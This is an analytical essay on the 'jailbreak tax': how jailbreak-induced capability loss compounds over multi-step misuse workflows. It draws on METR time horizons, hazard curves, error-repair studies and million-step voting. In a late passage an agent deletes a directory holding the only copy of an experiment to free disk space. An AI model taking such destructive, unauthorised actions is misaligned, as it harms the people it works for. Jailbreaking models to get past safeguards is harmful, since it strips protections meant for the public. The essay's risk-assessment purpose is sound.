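Murray and colleagues also allow for alternative routes. Within a tactic, an attacker may need several techniques to all work, may try several and need only one to work, or may have to choose one and stay with it. If two independent routes each work 60% of the time and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36, or 84%. If a jailbreak cuts each route's success rate by 10%, to 54%, that chance falls to about 79%, a relative loss of only 6%. An attacker who can try only one route loses the full 10%. An estimate that assumes a single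 route will therefore overstate how much a jailbreak lowers the chance of success when the attacker has others to try.

To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues do not ask how AI would change a probability that is already 85% or higher, and they do not split tactics that nearly always succeed into smaller parts. These shortcuts make sense for studying how much AI helps attackers, since raising 85% to 100% improves the chance of the whole attack by at most 18%. They would work poorly for studying a jailbreak tax, because a step that succeeds 98% of the time can still get much worse, and an attack may contain many such steps.

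These nine models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would account for attackers who fail to find a jailbreak, but a single factor can't represent poorer work at every step. In the running example, multiplying by 0.98 once would give 53%, while multiplying by it at every step gives 29%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions yet, because a panel of human experts estimated how AI changes the risk for only one of the nine models. Language models made the estimates for the other eight.

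Google DeepMind uses a different method to find the steps that matter. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven representative types of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used detailed records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate how much each stage had required, relative to the others, in historical cases. Their tests concentrated on these bottlenecks and were meant to show how far an AI model could reduce the time, effort or expertise each one requires.

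An attacker's total effort is the sum of the effort spent on each stage, whereas the overall chance of success is the product of the stages' success probabilities. If a bottleneck takes 80% of the effort and a jailbreak makes that stage take 10% more, the whole attack takes 8% more effort. The same increase in a stage that takes 1% of the effort adds only 0.1%. In the product, a 10% relative drop in any stage's success probability lowers the overall chance of success by 10%. Adding up effort fits an attacker who can keep working at a stage until it succeeds, like the one in the running example who redoes failed steps, while multiplying probabilities fits an attacker who gets one try.

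Rodriguez and colleagues saw signs of compounding errors in an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of their 50 challenges. It often made simple mistakes in the wording of commands, and these were especially damaging in tasks with several steps. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate compared with about 6% for exploiting security flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this may be because avoiding detection depends less on long sequences of perfect commands. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about current risk.

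### LeCun's argument

The best-known form of the multiplication argument applies to single tokens. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this makes errors compound exponentially. If each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, and the model can't correct the error later, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about four times in 100,000.

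Current models often write correct programs longer than that, so either e is far below 1% or the assumptions are wrong. The standard reply is that not every error is fatal. A programmer can give a variable any of a dozen names, and most sentences have many acceptable wordings. Even after a real mistake, the answer can still be right if the model corrects it a few lines later.

Sinha and colleagues, whose horizon formula rests on assumptions similar to LeCun's, point out that the same mathematics can support optimism, because small improvements in accuracy compound into much longer horizons, especially when accuracy is already high. A jailbreak tax reverses this effect by lowering accuracy, which is why the most reliable model in the earlier table had the most to lose.

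Under the reply to LeCun, success rates still multiply, but only across the actions where an error can be fatal. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions to complete the running example, and each goes right 98% of the time normally and 96% under the jailbreak. If every action counts as a step, retention on the whole workflow is 0.2%. If only 30 of the actions can ruin the workflow, retention is 54%.

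## How error rates change during a task and differ between tasks

In the running example, the model is as likely to fail at step 30 as at step 1, and it is equally reliable on every workflow. Real agents may fail more often as a session fills up with old output, or less often once they are past the hardest part. Some workflows are also much easier than others. These differences change how much a jailbreak lowers the chance of completing a long task.

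Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, can be used to describe error rates. The survival function S(t) is the chance of reaching point t without a failure. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In the running example, the hazard rate stays at 2% per step normally and 4% under the jailbreak throughout the task.

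### METR's time horizons

The most widely used data on how success falls with task length come from METR. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They gave agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time, meaning how long the task takes skilled people. A more able agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the resulting horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The UK AI Security Institute estimates similar horizons for hacking tasks.

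METR's time horizon estimates rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the last estimate. The interval is this wide because the test has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

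In January, METR (2026) estimated that the long-run doubling time for models' time horizons was 196 days, close to the original estimate of seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of about 129 days. At that pace, a jailbreak that halved a model's horizon would undo about four months of progress instead of seven.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's updated tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.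 A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can mark may therefore overstate what an agent can do in a workflow with many judgement calls.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose we measure a task's length by how long it would take a human, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps.

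The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

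People did not fit the model. Their success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, but it was still above 20% at 12 hours. If it had kept halving every hour and a half, it would have dropped to 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip.)

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

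The scale parameter λ is the task length at which success has fallen to about 37%. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls.

Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. At k = 0.37, it drops by about 35%. The formula then predicts that people who succeed half the time on tasks of an hour and a half will succeed 22% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which agrees with METR's data.

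Ord changed his mind because of this result, and in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He put the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6 and noted that k, and so the shape of the curve, had changed little as models improved. Newer models instead had a larger λ, so they failed less often at every stage of a task.

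Hamilton compared the fit of the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve for 14 AI models. Each curve fitted better for seven of them, and the logistic curve was slightly ahead overall. The curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates but differ at very high and very low ones. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

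The choice of curve strongly affects estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A jailbreak that lowers success on a step from 98% to 96% falls in this high-reliability range, where the data are least informative.

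### What a jailbreak costs when the hazard falls

If a jailbreak doubles the hazard at every point in a task, it squares the chance of success, however the hazard varies during the task. This is because the chance of success is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole task. A 90% chance of success drops to 81%, and a 50% chance drops to 25%. In the running example, the jailbreak reduces the success rate from 55% to 29%, close to the 30% that squaring would give.

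The change in the horizon, by contrast, depends on the curve's shape. On a Weibull curve, doubling the hazard divides the horizon by 2 to the power 1/k. The horizon halves if k is 1 and shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 if k is 0.6. With a low k, success changes slowly with task length, so tasks must be much shorter to restore the original success rate. METR's logistic curve gives a factor of about 2.4 for an agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord's 2025 essay states that halving the hazard always doubles every horizon, but this is true only when the hazard is constant.

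A jailbreak might instead act as if it made the task longer. An agent that has to decode and re-encode messages throughout a session has more work to do, and the extra work may be about as error-prone as the rest. If the effect is the same as doubling the task's length, the horizon halves by definition, and the loss of success depends on k:

| Shape of the curve | Success on a 50% task if the hazard doubles | Horizon shrinks by a factor of | Success on a 50% task if the length doubles | Horizon shrinks by a factor of |
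|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 25% | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| k = 0.6 | 25% | 3.2 | 35% | 2 |
| k = 0.37 | 25% | 6.5 | 41% | 2 |

An assessor who knew only how much a jailbreak had shortened an agent's horizon could therefore misjudge how much its success rate fell. If a jailbreak cut the horizon by a factor of 3.2, an agent with a constant hazard would succeed at 11% of the tasks it used to complete half the time. If k is 0.6, it would succeed at 25% of them.

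### Easy and hard tasks in the same average

When easy and hard tasks are mixed, the average hazard can fall over time even if the hazard on each task is constant. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easy tasks. A falling hazard therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. In 2025, Ord raised the possibility of a similar mixing effect in the human data, which combine people of different abilities.

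In one version of the running example, the model succeeds at every step on half of the workflows and at 96% of steps on the other half, so its average per-step success rate is still 98%. It completes all the easy workflows and 29% of the hard ones, so 65% of its 30-step runs succeed, compared with 55% if every step had a 98% chance of success. The average failure rate falls from 2% at the first step to 0.9% at the 30th, because most of the runs that get that far are on easy workflows. Multiplying the average success rate across steps therefore underestimates how many runs succeed whenever tasks differ in this way.

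The effect of a jailbreak then depends on which tasks it damages. If it doubles the error rate on each workflow, the easy workflows stay at 100% success per step and the hard ones fall to 92%. The average falls from 98% to 96%, as in the original example, but overall success falls only from 65% to 54%. If the jailbreak instead removes 2% of the successes at every step of every workflow, overall success falls from 65% to 35%, even though the benchmark average could be almost the same as in the first case.

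METR's results are direct evidence that its tasks are mixed in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time on the tasks with mixed results, and a jailbreak doubles the hazard on every task. Success would stay at 0% on the tasks it always failed, and at 100% on the tasks it always completed if it truly never fails on them. Average success would drop from 50% to about 42%, whereas it would drop to 25% if every task had started with a 50% success rate.

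That calculation probably understates the loss a little. METR runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task will pass all six runs about half the time. GPT-5 may therefore have had room to do worse on some of the tasks it always completed.

The mixing explanation also determines which columns of the table apply. If every task has its own constant hazard h, the average curve is the average of exp(−ht) over tasks, so doubling every h has the same effect as doubling t. A jailbreak that doubles all the hazards would then halve the horizon and, at k = 0.6, lower success from 50% to 35%. If the hazard instead falls during each run, the same jailbreak would lower success to 25% and shorten the horizon by a factor of 3.2.

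METR's data record whether each run succeeded, not where it went wrong, so the fitted curve alone can't separate the two explanations. Tasks of similar length clearly differ in difficulty, so mixing them must account for at least part of the falling hazard. But an attacker wants to complete a particular workflow, not a random sample of tasks. If the agent can complete that workflow easily, a jailbreak that only multiplies its errors will do little to stop it, and if the agent can't complete the workflow anyway, the jailbreak makes no difference.

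### Errors that lead to more errors

A hazard can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, only a failure of execution could produce a wrong total.

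The first experiments used open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run had fallen below 50% by the 15th turn. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models went longer without an error, although mid-sized models did about as well on the first turn.

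Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exercise went on. The drop could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the models' own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors. Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length but did not remove self-conditioning. Models with more than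 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct.

By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models, which learned through trial-and-error training to reason before they answer, stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not keep its accuracy stable. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks where older information no longer matters.

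Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, could not reliably add up more than a few values at once, while its thinking counterpart R1 managed more than 100. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 handled 2,176 values and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the steps are much simpler than most in a real workflow.

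Self-conditioning could amplify a jailbreak tax, but only where a mistake doesn't end the task. Once a mistake has ruined the whole workflow, later errors don't matter. When the agent can repair its mistakes or carry on despite them, each one stays in the session and may make the next more likely. If the error rate at each step equals a base rate plus half the share of earlier steps that went wrong, it settles at twice the base rate over a long enough run. A jailbreak that raises the base rate from 2% to 4% would then raise the long-run rate from 4% to 8%. The jailbreak still doubles the errors, but it adds four per 100 steps instead of two, and the agent has to find and fix them all.

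This amplification is probably weaker in current agents, since most of them reason before they act. It might return if a jailbreak worked by stopping the model from reasoning, or if it filled the session with failed attempts to decode a message. Sinha and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so both possibilities are guesses.

The researchers also looked for similar behaviour in more realistic agent tests. They read annotated records of failed runs to find agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of those mistakes. They judged that this behaviour appeared in about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step was wrong, and a repeated mistake may have another cause. For example, an agent might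 keep making the same search because it doesn't know a better one.

### Failures that appear in longer tasks

Agents can also fail on longer tasks in ways that short tests rarely show. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, HORIZON, to study these failures. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. The task's length would still be eight if an agent took 50 actions because it kept repeating a failed one.

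They then made tasks longer in a controlled way. In operating-system and database tasks, they added steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks or filters. In web tasks and simulated robot tasks, they joined several small tasks into one. This reduces the problem of mixed difficulty in METR's data, because the long tasks are built from the short ones. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories.

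Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, but the length at which it fell varied between types of task. Simulated robots could start failing after a small number of actions, while web agents could handle the same number. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a condition in the original instructions, became dominant in longer tasks. Another category covered mistakes that build on earlier ones, like the errors Sinha and colleagues produced. The failure categories are less certain than the fall in success, because a language model labeled the failures and Wang and colleagues checked its labels against human ones on only 40 runs.

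If agents on long tasks fail mainly by forgetting things, the jailbreak tax on short questions may be a poor guide to the loss on long tasks, because a multiple-choice question gives a model little to remember. A long jailbreak that stays in the session could crowd out instructions or intermediate results, and Zhu and colleagues did find that longer jailbreaks reduced accuracy more. But a jailbreak that makes a model slightly worse at biology may leave its planning and memory intact. HORIZON had no jailbroken runs, so it can't show which effect is more common.

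Some long runs fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovers. These collapses don't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its conversation history. The survey also describes coding agents whose runs show warning signs before they fail, which should not happen if each step's chance of failure were independent of earlier steps.

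Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right for jailbreaks too. The 30-step calculation gives an assessor a baseline for comparing measurements. If long runs fail mainly through collapses, a jailbreak's effect on them depends mainly on whether it makes collapses more likely. An agent could lose 2% of its accuracy on single questions without collapsing more often, or lose none and collapse twice as often.

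### Human time and difficulty

A more basic weakness of the hazard curves fitted to METR's data is that they treat human time as progress through a task, even though tasks that take people longer are usually also harder. A one-hour task in METR's collection is not the first hour of an eight-hour task. If an agent succeeds less often on eight-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, it may be failing because it has more steps to get right or because some of the steps are too hard for it.

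*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty mostly did rise this way, but it hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

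The flat stretch could make a jailbreak seem to reduce capability far more than it does. If a jailbreak cut an agent's horizon from 30 minutes to 3, the agent would seem to have lost 90% of its capability, when it had become only slightly worse at tasks of nearly equal difficulty. The flat stretch may also contribute to the low values of k, since success barely falls across a wide range of task lengths.

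Human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings from the people it recruited and relied on an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A comparison between a jailbroken agent and a helpful-only one on the same tasks should be similarly robust, because an error that scales all the human times by the same factor would cancel out of the ratio between the two agents' horizons.

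METR's definition of a long task also excludes many workflows that take a long time. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could hand them out to 1,000 people. Its long tasks can't easily be divided, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Parts of a harmful workflow may be more like the maths problems. For instance, an attacker who wants 500 tailored phishing emails only needs an agent that can write one, and if a jailbreak spoils 2% of them, the attacker loses about ten emails.

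## Noticing and repairing errors within a run

In the strictest version of the running example, one wrong step ruins the whole workflow, but a real agent can sometimes correct a mistake and continue. METR's success rates already include the effect of these corrections, so they can't show how a jailbreak would change an agent's ability to make them. Measuring that change requires counting all the errors an agent makes separately from those it fails to correct.

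### A model of repair

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e. The agent notices an error with probability d, and fixes an error it has noticed with probability c. It then repairs a share dc of its errors, and the share of steps that go wrong and stay wrong is:

residual error = e(1 − dc)

The chance of completing all n steps of a task is (1 − r)^n, where r is the residual error rate, the chance that a step contains an error the agent doesn't repair. If an agent notices 90% of its errors and fixes eight out of nine of the ones it notices, it repairs 80% of all its errors. In the running example, this cuts the residual error rate from 2% to 0.4% per step and raises the chance of completing the workflow from 55% to 89%.

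The jailbreak doubles the error rate to 4%. If the agent still repairs 80% of its errors, it completes the workflow 79% of the time. But the jailbreak may also make the agent worse at repair. If it notices only 75% of its errors and fixes 80% of those, it repairs 60% overall and completes the workflow 62% of the time.

| Effect of the jailbreak | Errors per step | Share repaired | Residual error | Success over 30 steps |
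|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 89% |
| More errors | 4% | 80% | 0.8% | 79% |
| Poorer repair | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 79% |
| Both | 4% | 60% | 1.6% | 62% |

In this example, cutting the repair rate from 80% to 60% lowers the success rate as much as doubling the error rate would, because it doubles the share of errors left unrepaired, from 20% to 40%. If the repair rate fell to 50%, the workflow would succeed only 74% of the time, even if the agent made no more errors than before. A jailbreak can therefore lower the success rate more by weakening the agent's ability to notice and fix errors than by causing more of them.

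In this example, a 2% reduction in per-step success doubles the residual error, while a 2% reduction in repair success raises it by only 8%. The loss in repair therefore matters more here only if the jailbreak damages repair much more than ordinary work. When both fall by the same percentage, the repair loss does more harm only if the agent repairs errors more reliably than it gets steps right the first time.

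Jailbreaks seem to harm reasoning more than recall, and repairing errors takes reasoning, so a larger loss in repair is plausible. No published study seems to have measured it. In a preliminary agent experiment, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on single questions. They scored whole tasks, so the extra loss could come from more errors, poorer repair or both. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by planting the same mistakes in the sessions of a jailbroken agent and a helpful-only one, then counting how many each agent notices and fixes.

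Repair also takes time, which the formula ignores. A simple model of a run has three states: on track, off track but recoverable, and failed. An error takes the agent off track and a repair brings it back, but the longer it stays off track, the more likely it is to fail, which is permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has a 3% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without repair, about 11% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If an off-track agent also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 64% do. Halving the chance of recovery lowers the figure to 48%, so a jailbreak that only made an agent slower to recover would still cause some runs to fail.

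### When a learner cannot recover

Researchers who train programs to imitate experts studied this problem well before language-model agents existed. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a learner that copies an expert's actions, for example in a racing game. The learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it may keep making mistakes. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

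*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive reason why the number of lost steps can grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that gets completely lost after its first mistake loses every remaining step, so a longer task brings both more chances to make that mistake and more steps to lose after it. In the running example, such a learner would lose 7.7 of the 30 steps on average without the jailbreak and 13 with it.

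The extra loss can grow in proportion to T instead if the learner has learned to recover. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations the learner had reached, and trained the learner on the answers. The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could limit the damage to two steps, the learner would lose at most 1.2 of the 30 steps on average without the jailbreak and 2.4 with it. If even the expert couldn't undo a mistake, u could be as large as T, and the extra loss could again grow quadratically.

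Quadratic growth in error is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that it is unavoidable on some tasks, even for a learner that can ask the expert what to do. Under different assumptions, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives an error bound that does not grow with task length for learners trained to assign high probability to the expert's actions.

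Many current agents have practised recovering from their own mistakes through trial-and-error training, but probably not much in sessions full of encoded text or role-play. A jailbreak could therefore put an agent in situations where it has not learned to recover, but this is a guess.

### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents working in desktop applications and browsers repaired 54.8% of their errors without help, while a different agent doing only web tasks repaired 32.8%. The median repair took two steps on the first set of tasks and three on the second, though one took 78. Agents usually noticed an error within about a step, but the time they needed to fix it varied much more.

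Among runs with errors, agents completed the task 60% of the time when they had repaired every error, 18% when they had repaired some and 21% when they had repaired none. Leaving even one error unrepaired seems to account for most of the drop in completion, although tasks on which agents can repair every error are probably easier to begin with.

In this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 errors per run and repaired 46% of them, while the newer, more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1.0 and repaired 66%. The older model therefore left about three times as many errors unrepaired per run, because it made 1.9 times as many and left 1.6 times as large a share of them in place. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken model's accuracy tends to be close to that of a model one or two levels weaker. If jailbreaks lower repair rates in the same way, the running example's fall of 20 percentage points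 would be realistic.

Smaller models correct a smaller share of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps. Recovery also depends on the type of error. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers corrupted a model's computations. The model still completed its task in 24% of runs with a malformed tool call, but never when the fault made it repeat a single token until it reached the output limit, because the test software then ended the run.

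Agents repair mistakes more easily when the environment gives them detailed feedback. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Agents doing software engineering often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback.

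According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, asking a model to check its own reasoning without outside feedback does not reliably improve that reasoning and can make it worse. The model may "correct" a step that was right. In the running example, an agent that repairs 80% of its errors but spoils one correct step in 200 is left with an error rate of about 0.9% instead of 0.4%. If it spoils more than about one correct step in 60, it would do better not to check.

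Agents also catch explicit errors more often than plausible ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors from faulty tools but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable. They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of these runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of the 68, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. Agents did not fully remove the error in any of the 95 runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents repair mistakes, but it does show that agents can have evidence of a mistake and still fail to fix it.

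### Finding the step that went wrong

A second model could look for errors that the working agent misses. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 runs in which people had labelled every step as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to label too many steps as correct.

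Rahman and colleagues tested how well six leading models could locate the first mistake in a run. The best model located it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and accuracy was much lower on longer runs. Larger models did no better. However, a model with only 4 billion parameters that the researchers trained for this work outperformed all six.

That result matters for the jailbreak tax because the checker doesn't have to be the jailbroken model. If a separate model or an ordinary test program finds the errors, the jailbreak may not affect noticing them. The working agent still has to fix them, so the tax on fixing would remain. Judging a jailbroken agent only by how well it checks itself could therefore underestimate what a larger system built around it can do.

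### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that checking can stop errors from compounding. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that attempt the puzzle in one go usually fail within a few hundred moves.

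Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. This meant no call had to read a long history, which can cause a model to make mistakes.

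The software asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes picks the right one with this probability:

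chance of a correct vote = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that gets one in 1,000 answers wrong has practically no chance of completing a million-move solution unaided. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, which raises the chance of completing the solution to 99.9%. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

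The calculation assumes that repeated answers fail independently. In a trial on 10,000 positions, the model never got the same one wrong in two separate runs. In the full experiment, though, a few positions caused repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors.

If the same voting worked in the running example, the chance of completing the workflow would be 99.97% without the jailbreak and 99.8% with it, and the jailbreak would add only about 4% to the number of calls. But a jailbreak could also make the model repeat the same error across votes. If the model misreads an encoded instruction the same way every time, the wrong answer wins the vote. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at any step, extra votes make failure more likely.

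The method worked because the puzzle is easy to split into small steps. The strategy is known in advance, a short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs, and the software can check whether two answers match. A proposed move also has no effect until the vote is over. If each call had to produce many moves, complete answers would rarely match, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

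Few harmful workflows are likely to meet all these conditions. For example, an intruder in an unfamiliar network has to work out the plan along the way, and two good ways to proceed may look nothing alike. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also had agents split up a task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave open which important problems can't be split this way.

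### Errors that an agent cannot repair

An agent's actions may have effects that it can't undo, whereas a solver can go back and correct a line of mathematics. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Attempts at repair can also do damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which an agent lost the confirmation of an action and tried again, repeating the action's outside effects in 53% of trials.

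In misuse settings, some errors alert a defender, who may then cut off the attacker's access. Others end that access directly, such as when an agent crashes the machine it is working through. In laboratory work, a mistake may spoil material that the attacker can't easily replace. Understanding what went wrong can't save the current attempt in these cases, though it may help with another one.

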